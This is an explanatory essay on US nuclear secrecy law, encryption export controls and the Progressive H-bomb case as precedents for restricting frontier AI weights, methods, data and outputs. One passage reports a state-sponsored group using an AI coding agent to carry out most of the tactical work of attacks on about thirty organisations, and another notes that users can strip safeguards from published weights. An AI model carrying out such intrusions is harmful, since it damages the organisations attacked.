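# Nuclear secrecy, biosecurity oversight and encryption controls as precedents for restricting AI

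## What happened to encryption controls, and what would AI controls restrict?

Information restrictions stop people from publishing, sharing or exporting technical knowledge that others could use to do serious harm. The United States has used them on a large scale in three fields since 1945. Its laws keep nuclear weapons design secret, its research agencies attach conditions to work with dangerous pathogens, and for about fifty years it limited exports of strong encryption, the scrambling that keeps messages and payments private. All three are now precedents in the debate over restricting frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Opponents of restrictions usually cite encryption, because the government largely gave up controlling it. Supporters answer that frontier AI is more like bomb design or pathogen research.

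### The encryption controls of the 1990s

After the Second World War, encryption was almost entirely a military technology, and the US government licensed all of it as a munition. According to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000), an exporter needed a separate State Department licence for each sale, naming the product and the final customer, and approval took weeks or months. The department could refuse a licence even if the buyer could easily get the same product from another country. Munitions law did not require it to consider foreign supply, although the Commerce Department had to do so when licensing goods with both civilian and military uses.

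This caused little trouble while hardly anyone outside government wanted encryption. Then in 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met communicate securely, and academic work on the subject grew quickly. Officials sought the kind of legal control over this research that they had over atomic energy but failed to get it, though they could still control products.

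The export controls restricted encryption by the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, agreed to quick export approval for certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as much work to find by trial and error. An ordinary personal computer of 1992 could break a 40-bit key in a month or so, which made it poor protection for a company's product plans. But the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and producing a second, stronger version for the home market cost money, so many firms sold the weak version to everyone. Diffie and Landau argue that the government came to value the controls at least as much for this effect at home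 as for their effect abroad.

Strong encryption spread abroad despite the controls. The programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, an email encryption program with keys far longer than the rules allowed. People uploaded it only to sites in the United States, but foreign users soon had it. According to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), the Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years and then dropped the matter. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface designed for scanning, and the government did not try to stop it.

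Industry objected to the lost sales. One 1998 study projected losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, but that range is too wide to be strong evidence. A 1999 count by George Washington University researchers, which Kehl and colleagues also report, is better evidence. It found that more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries made or distributed encryption products, which were on average about as good as the American ones. By then the controls were mostly denying sales to American firms. Civil-liberties groups argued that the rules weakened everyone's privacy and that requiring a licence to publish code was a prior restraint, a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication. Several researchers took the prior restraint claim to court, with mixed results.

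The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) sided with the critics. It concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm and recommended looser export rules, even though many of the sixteen experts who wrote it were former officials and thirteen had security clearances.

The government loosened its encryption controls in steps. In November 1996 President Clinton ordered most commercial encryption off the munitions list, and the Commerce Department's licensing office, the Bureau of Export Administration, took over its regulation that December. For the next two years companies could export 56-bit products fairly freely if they promised to develop systems that let the authorities recover keys. Few customers wanted such systems, and in September 1998 the administration eased the 56-bit rules and began to drop the key-recovery requirement.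 By 1999 a bill that would have gone much further had 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, a majority. Vice President Al Gore announced in September 1999 that the administration would change the rules itself. The new rules, which the computer industry's trade association called "truly a sea change" (CCIA 2000), took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could now export retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review, and people who posted open-source encryption code only had to notify the government.

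Some encryption controls remained. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* notes that the relaxation announced in 1999 did not apply to countries on the US terrorism list, and that the government kept tighter rules for foreign government customers and for equipment that protects national communications networks.

### What each side takes from the story

Critics of AI controls see the same thing happening again. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, draw the usual lesson that export controls struggle against software that anyone can copy and share at almost no cost, which includes published AI models. Muffett, a security engineer, groups AI in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless* with encryption, the Unix source code and pirated music, all of which owners or governments tried and failed to lock up. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models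 like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, argues more broadly that controls on software and data have done far worse than controls on physical goods.

Diffie and Landau, who opposed the encryption policy, judge that it succeeded for forty of its fifty years. It broke down when the internet created mass demand for encryption and volunteers around the world began writing the software. It also never covered the underlying mathematics, which researchers had been publishing openly since the 1970s. The encryption case is therefore good evidence about controls on a popular product whose principles are already public. It is weaker evidence about controls on knowledge that few people have and few need, so it does not show that information controls fail in general.

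Supporters of AI controls reply that dangerous AI capabilities are like knowledge of how to build a bomb or a pathogen, about which most people accept some secrecy. According to Antipov's *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе* (2026), CIA director John Ratcliffe likened the most capable models to digital nuclear weapons in June 2026. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as precedent for restricting some AI research before publication. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) objects that nuclear weapons require special materials that inspectors can trace, whereas AI is mostly software.

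People debating AI restrictions often group together controls that have little in common. For example, a rule against publishing trained models would restrict different people from a rule against publishing training methods, and the two would fail in different ways.

### Four things an AI control could restrict

**Model weights** are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Together with the code to run them, they make up a working model. Most leading US companies keep their weights private and sell access over the internet (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*). Other developers publish open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. A control on weights might require a company to get a licence before sending them abroad. The Biden administration issued such a rule in January 2025 for closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational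 operations, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect. The rule did not cover open weights. According to press reports in August 2026, the US government's plan to review new models before release also covered only closed models (Digital Journal, 2026, *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*).

**Algorithmic insights** are methods that make AI training or use more effective, not trained models themselves. Suppose a researcher finds a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power. The finding might fit on a few pages, and a competent team elsewhere could apply it to its own models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that such insights could let more groups build powerful systems with fewer resources, and suggests that security for them has received less attention than security for weights.

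**Training data** is the material a model learns from. A control might bar public datasets from including a laboratory's measurements of which mutations help a virus spread, so that developers cannot train a model on those measurements. They would be sensitive even without AI, so of the possible AI controls, restricting training data is the closest to older restrictions on scientific information.

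**Outputs** are what a model produces for its users. For example, KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) reports that the ATOMIC Act, a bill before Congress in August 2026, lists a model generating secret nuclear weapons information as an "AI nuclear incident". A government can also restrict outputs by restricting who may use the model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Foreign customers had been receiving the models' answers over the internet, while the weights stayed with the company. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off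 for everyone.

### Five ways to restrict information

The most sweeping method is automatic classification, which makes information secret by law from the moment it exists. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The US example is Restricted Data, the legal category for information on nuclear weapons design, special nuclear material and its use for energy. This information stays secret unless the government removes it from the category. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out that the information need not come from the government, so a private physicist could in principle create it by accident.

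To stop publication through the courts, officials must learn about each document before it is published and ask a judge to forbid its publication. The US government did this in 1979 over a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb. Such an order binds only the people the court can reach.

Governments can also require scientists to accept oversight as a condition of research funding. The United States has mainly used this approach for dual-use research of concern, which is life-science research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge directly usable for serious harm. Funding conditions give governments less control over companies that pay for their own research, and Woodward and Rogoyski put private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025.

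Export licensing requires government permission to send goods, software or technical information abroad or to foreign nationals. On paper it leaves Americans free to share things among themselves, but it can easily restrict them too when something is delivered online. In the 1990s, the government counted posting encryption software on the internet as an export, and in 2026 American users also lost access because of the order about foreign users.

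The remaining method is voluntary withholding. Around 1980, after the failed bid to control cryptography research, an academic committee proposed that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA for comment. AI companies already withhold a good deal, mostly for commercial reasons. Some also practise managed access, giving sensitive capabilities only to vetted users. It can be hard to tell how voluntary this is. Antipov reports that OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 model in mid-2026 to a small group of customers and let the US government vet each one, which critics regard as effectively a form of licensing.

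### Tests for comparing the precedents

Whether a past restriction is a good guide to AI depends partly on the **severity of the harm** it was meant to prevent. Officials warned that encryption would stop them reading the messages of terrorists and drug dealers. A nuclear weapon or an engineered pandemic could kill far more people than that loss of intelligence would. For AI, the relevant measure is uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model over other available sources. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, judged in 2024 that there was too little evidence of added risk either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out ever restricting them. There is more evidence now, at least on hacking. In 2025 a state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, and the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical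 work. But only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems.

Restriction can also do harm, depending on the **defensive value of wide access**. Encryption has about as much defensive value as anything could, because its purpose is to protect people, while a bomb design protects none of its readers. AI falls somewhere between. In July 2025 a Google agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, early enough for it to be fixed before attackers could exploit it. A country without access to such tools would still face attackers who have them.

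The effect of one government's restriction depends on how many others hold the technology independently. By 1999 encryption clearly had too many holders for such a restriction to matter. On AI the sources disagree. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) describes development spread over tens of firms and countries, while Woodward and Rogoyski count only a small number of firms, in two countries, at the very top. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) recounts that Chinese companies have kept publishing open weights. One of them, Zhipu, released GLM 5.2 the day after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which argues against restricting open models, puts GLM 5.2 within one percentage point of the leading American models. Tests of dangerous skills show a wider gap. In July 2026, British and American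 government evaluators tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open-weight model, on 41 hard software-exploitation tasks. It never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models averaged about twenty. A restriction could help protect such a lead while it lasts.

A stolen bomb design is useless without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so nuclear controls have never relied on secrecy alone. These materials are a chokepoint, a scarce physical input without which the information cannot be used. Encryption had no chokepoint because it ran on any personal computer. Frontier AI has a partial one in advanced chips, and two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. The chokepoint is tightest for training. Running a finished frontier model takes far less computing power, but still more than a hobbyist owns. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters,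 so at one byte each its weights alone would fill about 2.8 terabytes of memory.

Finally, it matters **whether a release can be undone**. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) stresses that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Users can then strip out the safeguards. A published training method is just as hard to recall, and nobody could have withdrawn PGP either. But a government can have a hosted model withdrawn even after the world has started using it. ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* contrasts this with the encryption debates, which were about whether a product could leave the country. The Commerce Department had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 withdrawn on 12 June 2026 and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude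 Fable 5*, reversed the decision on 30 June.

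## How does US law make nuclear information secret from birth?

The born-secret rule for Restricted Data comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. In *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, Quist writes that the 1954 Act and its 1946 predecessor are the only US statutes that set up a programme to restrict the spread of information.

Section 2014(y) of title 42 of the U.S. Code defines "Restricted Data". According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the term covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material; and the use of that material to produce energy. Special nuclear material is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, which can fuel both bombs and reactors.

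For most American government secrets, the president sets the rules by executive order, and an authorised official must decide that a particular piece of information meets them. These orders generally cover only information the government owns or controls. President Carter's 1978 order, for example, barred officials from classifying private research that drew on no classified information, unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. Officials do not have to decide to classify Restricted Data, though they may have to work out whether a new document falls within the definition. Quist points out that, in theory, they exercise real judgement about risk only when they consider releasing the information.

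### Why Congress did this in 1946

Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before the government did. In 1939 and 1940 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee working in New York, pressed his colleagues to hold back papers on nuclear fission, and by June 1940 a committee of scientists was reviewing such papers before publication. One of the papers they withheld showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had measured the same property wrongly, so they rejected graphite and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. But withholding papers also drew attention to the research. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) recounts how the Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov noticed in 1942 that America's leading nuclear scientists had stopped publishing. He concluded that their work had become secret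 and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start building a bomb.

After the war, many scientists wanted basic research to be free again. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, in December 1945, tried to separate basic science, which anyone could publish, from technical information, which the government could restrict. His committee dropped the distinction after nearly four months of hearings. One witness said that scientific knowledge and practical know-how ran into one another "in indescribable confusion". News of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada also made the senators more cautious.

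Secretary of War Robert Patterson also told the committee that the Espionage Act did not clearly stop people from passing on militarily valuable information that private individuals had discovered. The committee responded with a new category, Restricted Data. The committee didn't expect the secrets to last, and its report described them as things that other nations "can and will discover".

In the early years, the born-secret rule restricted few people outside the government's own programme. The government owned nearly all the country's fissile material, and almost all new nuclear knowledge came from its own facilities or from contractors who had already agreed to secrecy. By contrast, private companies do most of the work on frontier AI.

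### How the 1954 Act let industry in

By 1953 American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, but they needed secret reactor data to do so. In 1954 Congress replaced the 1946 Act with one that left the definition of Restricted Data almost unchanged but made the data easier to share and release. Under the 1946 Act, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge, could release information only if publication would not adversely affect national defence and security. The 1954 Act allows release if publication would not create "undue risk", so officials can accept some risk in return for industrial or scientific benefits.

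In April 1955 the AEC began issuing permits that let companies use Restricted Data for civilian purposes. The permits still exist. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits for Access to Restricted Data*, applicants must be American and have a business use for the information, and each employee who sees it needs a security clearance. The permits never cover weapons design. Companies working on uranium enrichment must also license their inventions to the government at reasonable royalties and report to it every quarter.

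The Energy Department, which inherited the AEC's powers over this information, now decides what to declassify. According to the U.S. Code's *Control of Information*, it must continuously review all Restricted Data and release whatever it can without undue risk. For information mainly about the military use of nuclear weapons, the Defense Department must agree, and the President settles any dispute. The two departments can also move such information into a category confusingly called Formerly Restricted Data. The information remains classified, but military staff can see it with an ordinary military clearance.

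Once the government declassifies a whole subject, later discoveries in it are normally unclassified from the start. In August 1948, for example, the AEC opened all of mathematics and most physical and biological research that did not involve fission, weapons or the heaviest elements. This makes declassification hard to reverse. An Energy Department lawyer told Congress in 1980 that he doubted the department could take back information it had properly released. However, a 1998 regulation lets officials classify new findings in a declassified subject if they have not spread widely. Since 2013 the government has also been able to return some weapons design information from Formerly Restricted Data to the stricter Restricted Data category, but the public never had access to that information.

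### Crimes and court orders

The main offence, *Communication of Restricted Data* in the U.S. Code, applies to anyone who has the data, lawfully or not. Its two parts differ in what the person must have intended or had reason to believe. Separate provisions of the Code cover people who obtain the data (*Receipt of Restricted Data*) and insiders who pass it on (*Disclosure of Restricted Data*).

| Section | Who and what it covers | Mental state required | Maximum penalty |
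|---|---|---|---|
| 2274(a) | Anyone who communicates Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison, a $100,000 fine, or both |
| 2274(b) | Anyone who communicates it | Reason to believe someone will use it to injure the United States or secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Ten years, a $50,000 fine, or both |
| 2275 | Anyone who acquires it | The same intent as in 2274(a) | Life in prison |
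| 2276 | Anyone who alters or tampers with it | The same intent as in 2274(a) | Life in prison |
| 2277 | Current or former officials, service members, contractors and licensees who disclose it | Knowing disclosure, with knowledge or reason to believe that the data is restricted and the recipient unauthorised | A $12,500 fine |
| 2280 | Anyone who is violating the Act or about to do so | None of its own | A court order to stop |

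Section 2278 sets a ten-year time limit for prosecuting the main offences, and section 2279 leaves the ordinary espionage laws in force alongside them.

A physicist outside government who publishes an independent discovery probably has no wish to harm the country, so prosecutors would have to rely on the words "reason to believe" in section 2274(b) and show that the physicist had reason to expect harmful use. Merely possessing Restricted Data is not a crime. Energy Department officials also conceded in 1980 that they could not make private researchers submit their work for review before publication.

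Section 2280 lets the government act before publication. If the Energy Department believes someone is about to break the Act, the Attorney General can ask a judge for an order to stop them. The government must show that the planned conduct would violate the Act, but it doesn't have to convince a jury. It used this power against the magazine *The Progressive* in the 1979 hydrogen bomb case.

### What happened to private discoveries

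At first the AEC relied on requests. In March 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

It was less clear whether the AEC could have forced it to do so. In 1947 the Attorney General had advised that Congress probably meant the Act to cover private work, but he suggested an amendment to remove any doubt, and Congress never passed one. The question became pressing in 1960, when several American companies proposed to develop **gas centrifuges**, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The AEC feared that centrifuges would make bomb material cheaply in small plants that were easy to hide. But private firms in Western Europe had done much of the recent research, so keeping American companies out would put them at a disadvantage.

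The AEC decided to give the companies access on its own terms. From April 1961, its permit conditions applied to centrifuge work even if a company did not want to see government data. The government's own contractors then got well ahead of the companies, and by 1964 AEC staff were proposing to end private access. According to Quist, the AEC asked four companies in the mid-to-late 1960s to stop their centrifuge research, and all four complied. This ended their projects and cost the country some competition in a promising technology, but it also meant that fewer people learned how to build the machines. The benefit was limited because European work continued, and A. Q. Khan took designs from the Dutch centrifuge programme to Pakistan in the 1970s.

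Meanwhile, the AEC was trying to write a general rule for what it called Private Restricted Data. Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, objected in 1965 that controlling private knowledge was so drastic that Congress would have mentioned it explicitly. Franklin Parks, the AEC lawyer responsible for the rule, admitted that Barrett's argument had "substantial merit", but replied that Barrett had ignored the mood of 1946, when the public and Congress wanted above all to protect the secret of the bomb.

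The Justice Department eventually accepted the rule on condition that the AEC remove its references to criminal penalties. The New York City Bar Association still objected, arguing that nothing in the reports, testimony or hearings on either Act dealt with private data. That claim is slightly overstated, since Patterson had raised private discoveries in 1946, but he was describing a gap in the Espionage Act, not explaining the new definition. The commissioners remained unconvinced in January 1969 and asked for more outside legal advice, and they never issued the rule.

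Later that year KMS Industries, a Michigan company, told the AEC about its work on **laser fusion**, which uses powerful lasers to heat small fuel pellets until they release fusion energy. The company hoped to generate power, but the AEC saw that the research could also help in designing thermonuclear weapons. The AEC had no general rule to rely on, so it went back to contracts that paid companies nothing but gave it a legal basis for controlling what they published.

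Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the company's subsidiary KMS Fusion, applied for a patent on fuel pellets in July 1970. That October the government put the application under a secrecy order, which delayed it for four years. After the order ended in 1974, the Patent Office rejected his claims under a separate ban on weapons patents, on the ground that the invention was useful only in a nuclear weapon. A federal court overturned the rejection in June 1980, with the Energy Department on Brueckner's side. The secrecy order kept information that might have helped weapons designers out of print, but by 1974 the government no longer thought the application needed protection.

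Brueckner's wait was not unusual. In 1980 the Energy Department was sponsoring secrecy orders on 76 private patent applications, and such orders lasted eleven years on average. Inventors can ask for compensation, but companies with access permits must waive claims over secrecy orders on inventions that result from that access.

The government also classified some privately produced information about **SILEX**, a process that enriches uranium with lasers. Under AEC rules dating from the late 1960s and early 1970s, researchers could openly study new ways of separating isotopes until a method had reasonable potential to produce practical quantities of special nuclear material. Quist jokes that such information becomes classified in "adolescence" rather than at birth. The 1998 regulation added a safeguard for private research by allowing only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary to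 classify it, personally and in writing. The Secretary first used that power on 26 June 2001, for the SILEX information.

The decision was meant to keep another way of making bomb material from spreading, and it allowed the developers to share that information only with authorised people. The project continued, and in 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a commercial plant based on the process, although its backers did not build it. Secrecy is easier for an enrichment company than for most companies, because it sells uranium and does not need to publish its methods.

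### How often the government enforces the Act

Prosecutions are rare, and the known cases mostly involve insiders who offered secrets to foreign governments. When the House Committee on Government Operations investigated in 1980, the only reported cases under section 2274 involved espionage. The FBI and the Justice Department told Congress that year that they had little hope of convicting private citizens. In 1979, the government had sought court orders against two publications, *The Progressive* and a student newspaper in Berkeley, California, but it prosecuted nobody over either.

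The later cases fit the same pattern. Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a former physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, received a five-year sentence in 2015 for offering nuclear weapons information to an undercover FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official.

The best-known recent defendants are Jonathan Toebbe, a US Navy nuclear engineer, and his wife Diana. In 2020 he wrote to a foreign government offering to sell information about the reactors in Virginia-class submarines. The FBI obtained the letter, and agents posing as buyers paid him about $100,000 in cryptocurrency. Toebbe left memory cards for them at agreed places while his wife acted as lookout. Both pleaded guilty to conspiring to communicate Restricted Data. In November 2022 a judge sentenced him to more than 19 years in prison and her to more than 21.

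The Toebbe case confirms that the Act covers naval reactors as well as bombs, and that the penalties can be severe. It is little guide to how the Act applies to private discoveries, because Toebbe had a security clearance and was selling the Navy's own secrets, which ordinary classification could also have protected.

### Criticisms and the government's answers

The oldest complaint is that the definition covers far too much. In 1953 Oscar Ruebhausen, who chaired a New York bar committee on atomic energy, urged Congress to reverse the presumption so that nuclear information would be "born free" unless it concerned weapons or the AEC had a specific reason to withhold it. An expert panel advised Congress in 1956 to limit born secrecy to nuclear weapons. The next year, the patent lawyer Theodore Kenyon said that outsiders dared not publish anything original because they could not tell what the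 AEC had already released.

The AEC replied that its principles had not held back civilian nuclear power and that new work in declassified subjects was already unrestricted. It also warned that the panel's plan would give the military more say over what stayed secret. Congress kept the definition. Over the next two decades, the AEC and its successors released much reactor technology, which eased the problem for industry but left the law as broad as before.

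Critics also say that declassification is too slow. A 1953 House bill would have ended the secrecy of each piece of Restricted Data after three years unless the AEC found that it was still dangerous. Congress dropped the idea, so the secrecy has no expiry date. More recent complaints concern Formerly Restricted Data. In *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”*, the Federation of American Scientists says it wants to abolish the category and put its contents under the ordinary classification system. The Public Interest Declassification Board, an official advisory body, has made the milder proposal that records in the category more than 25 years old go through the same review as other classified records.

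The government's best answer is that it has sometimes released too much information. Between 1955 and 1978 it declassified large amounts to promote nuclear power, and some of this helped other countries progress towards nuclear weapons more than officials had expected. India's nuclear test in 1974 added to the concern. In 1981 Congress gave the Energy Department power to control some nuclear information that was no longer classified. Officials have also tried to correct the error of withholding too much. Under the 1998 regulation, they must release information when there is significant doubt about the need to classify it, although Quist questions whether the Act allows that standard.

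The most serious objection is constitutional. The New York City Bar Association argued in 1967 that the AEC's proposed controls on private data would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and that enforcing them with criminal penalties would deny people due process. Parks had already concluded that such restrictions on speech were a reasonable use of government power to protect national security. In 1980 the Energy Department told Congress that born secrecy was as vital in an age of nuclear proliferation and terrorism as it had been after the Second World War. It added that the Act had worked in 1979, because judges had granted the orders the Department asked for.

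Congressman Paul McCloskey found this unconvincing, since other people had published the information anyway. At a hearing in March 1980, he asked whether the department's main weapon was the threat of using the law rather than the law itself. The department's deputy general counsel, Eric Fygi, answered that this "may very well be true". A threat can work well on companies that depend on government permits, as the four centrifuge firms did, and on scientists who need security clearances, but it works less well on a writer or foreign researcher who needs neither.

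## What did the Progressive H-bomb case settle?

The Energy Department could not easily threaten *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, that had a circulation of about 40,000 and needed no nuclear permits. In 1978 its managing editor, Sam Day, hired the freelance writer Howard Morland to investigate secrecy in the hydrogen bomb programme. The government sued in March 1979 to stop Morland's article, and a federal court kept it out of print for six months. Robert Warren, the judge who issued the order, believed that no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

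### How Morland wrote the article

Morland was a former air force pilot who had taken only a few science courses at university. He wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and he thought people would take the bomb more seriously if they could see it as a factory product. In a talk about the case, Morland (2005) says he also hoped to provoke a legal challenge to the Atomic Energy Act.

Morland began in January 1978 by asking a university physics seminar whether anyone knew the H-bomb secret, and a student gave him a lead. He read encyclopedias and, with a $500 travel allowance from the magazine, took unclassified tours of six factories that made bomb components. He also interviewed five prominent experts, but each either didn't know the secret or didn't want to help. The breakthrough came that November at Los Alamos, when a veteran of the wartime bomb project made a passing remark about a published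 drawing. Morland maintained that all his sources were unclassified. But a hint from someone who may have known the secret is better evidence than an encyclopedia entry, so the article was not purely a compilation of published facts.

The government found out about the article because people sent it copies. A draft reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, who urged the magazine not to print it and then passed it to the Energy Department. On 27 February 1979 Day sent the department the finished version and asked it to check the accuracy. Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data. Judge Warren's first opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (March 1979), records that they offered to help rewrite those parts so that the rest could appear. The magazine's lawyer answered on 7 March that it would publish everything unless a court promptly stopped it. The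 government sued the next day and won a temporary order the day after.

### What the two sides claimed

The government's theory required only that the article fit the Act's definition of Restricted Data and that the publisher have the state of mind the Act specifies, as the press lawyer Goodale (1979) explained in *'Born Classified'*. The government did not accuse anyone of stealing or leaking documents.

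The government's witnesses included three cabinet secretaries and the physicist Hans Bethe, whose own article on the hydrogen bomb the Atomic Energy Commission had cut in 1950. *The United States vs. The Progressive* (1979) excerpts affidavits in which government scientists swore that no public source correctly described the type of weapon in the American stockpile. They said that the existing H-bomb powers had taken between two and nine years to go from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, and that the *Progressive* article would shorten this time for other countries. One government witness admitted to having no scientific training and relied on what the others had sworn.

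Defence witnesses, some of them from the Livermore weapons laboratory, answered that the ideas were common knowledge among physicists. One thought a competent physicist would arrive at them within hours. The defence also argued that people inside the secret programme are poor judges of what outsiders can work out, because insiders already know the answer. One of the defence's sources was the published version of Bethe's 1950 article.

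*Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), a book by four physicists who gave evidence against the government, adds that the article contained no dimensions or other numbers. A country starting from it would still have needed a multibillion-dollar programme. But George Stanford, one of the four, had warned Day that the article might prompt some country to begin work it would not otherwise have begun, and all four thought Morland could have made his case against secrecy with far less detail.

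Morland and the editors refused to seek security clearances, so their lawyers could read the secret filings but they could not. The court order also restricted what they could say in public. In June the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, told MPR (1979) that he could not say whether a Milwaukee newspaper's article on the subject was accurate, although his side had filed it as evidence.

### Warren's reasoning

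On 26 March Warren granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the court decides the case. The government had to show that it would probably win and that it would suffer irreparable harm without the order.

Warren granted the injunction under the Atomic Energy Act. He held that the Act's ban on communicating Restricted Data applied to publishing it in a magazine, and that the law was neither vague nor too broad. He did not discuss whether Congress had meant to cover a private citizen's own deductions, a question government lawyers had argued about in the 1960s.

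Warren also had to find that the defendants had "reason to believe" someone would use the data to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Knoll had sworn that publication would benefit the country. Warren found against him, mainly because some of the data was not public. This reasoning is weak, because a publisher can reveal a secret without having any reason to expect harm. Officials had told the editors in early March that publication would help other nations, which is better evidence. But if an official warning is enough, the government can meet this requirement against any publisher by issuing one.

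The defence relied on **the Pentagon Papers case** of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren replied that those papers were between three and twenty years old, and that the government had shown little risk beyond embarrassment. But Oakes (1982), one of the appeals judges who had voted to let the New York Times publish, recalls in *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint Since the Pentagon Papers* that he had doubts about one cable and some material on Thailand. The government had also predicted serious damage to relations with several countries. The hydrogen bomb was old too, as the United States had first tested one more than twenty-six years before Warren ruled. But a working weapon principle stays useful for much longer than a diplomatic record, so Warren was right to treat the two differently.

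Warren's strongest point was that a specific law applied this time. In the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, the government had relied on espionage laws that punish disclosure but do not clearly let judges prevent it, whereas section 2280 of the Atomic Energy Act expressly allows injunctions. But Congress cannot authorise an order that the First Amendment forbids, so Warren also applied Justice Potter Stewart's test from the 1971 case, which requires direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the nation.

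The evidence probably did not meet that test. Warren accepted that nobody builds a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he thought the article "could possibly" help a medium-sized country develop one faster. Oakes objects that harm that only could happen is speculative and cannot justify a prior restraint. He somewhat overstates the inconsistency, because Warren concluded in his last finding of fact that publication will cause direct and immediate damage by speeding up other countries' work. But Warren did not explain how he got from "could" to "will", and "immediate" is not a natural word for harm that would come only after years of development. He compared the article to reports of troop movements in wartime, which the Supreme Court had said in 1931 a government might keep out of print, but an enemy can act on those reports within days.

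Warren seems to have decided the matter by comparing the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct the error. Wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. He called this difference the "disparity of risk". He also thought the injunction would do the public little harm, because people could debate nuclear policy without knowing how the bomb worked.

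The argument implies that a judge should stop an article's publication whenever the probability that it leads to a nuclear disaster, multiplied by the damage from that disaster, is greater than the harm from wrongly delaying the article. If the disaster would be a million times worse than the delay, a probability of just over one in a million is enough to justify stopping it. Oakes objects that judges who use this test will always err on the side of restraint when the feared disaster is big enough.

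The size of the harm still matters, but the objection means that a judge needs a careful estimate of *p*, counting only the risk that publication adds and that an injunction could prevent. Warren had little to base such an estimate on. He relied on written statements and turned down a proposal for an independent panel of experts because he thought it would only produce more conflicting opinions. He did offer to appoint two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a chairman to mediate, an idea from the Federation of American Scientists. According to *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), this last-minute plea for voluntary cuts failed.

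### Can public facts become secret when combined?

The government admitted that some of Morland's material was already public, but argued that it could censor even public information if someone combined it in a way that created a grave danger. This **compilation argument** goes further than ordinary secrecy, since each fact may be legal to print alone.

Warren was sympathetic to the argument, but he did not have to accept it in full because he found that the article also contained vital concepts that were not public. He pointed out that a writer needs skill to recognise which facts matter and to guess correctly what the sources leave out. His example was the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from photographs in *Life* magazine. Very few people who saw the photographs could have done the same.

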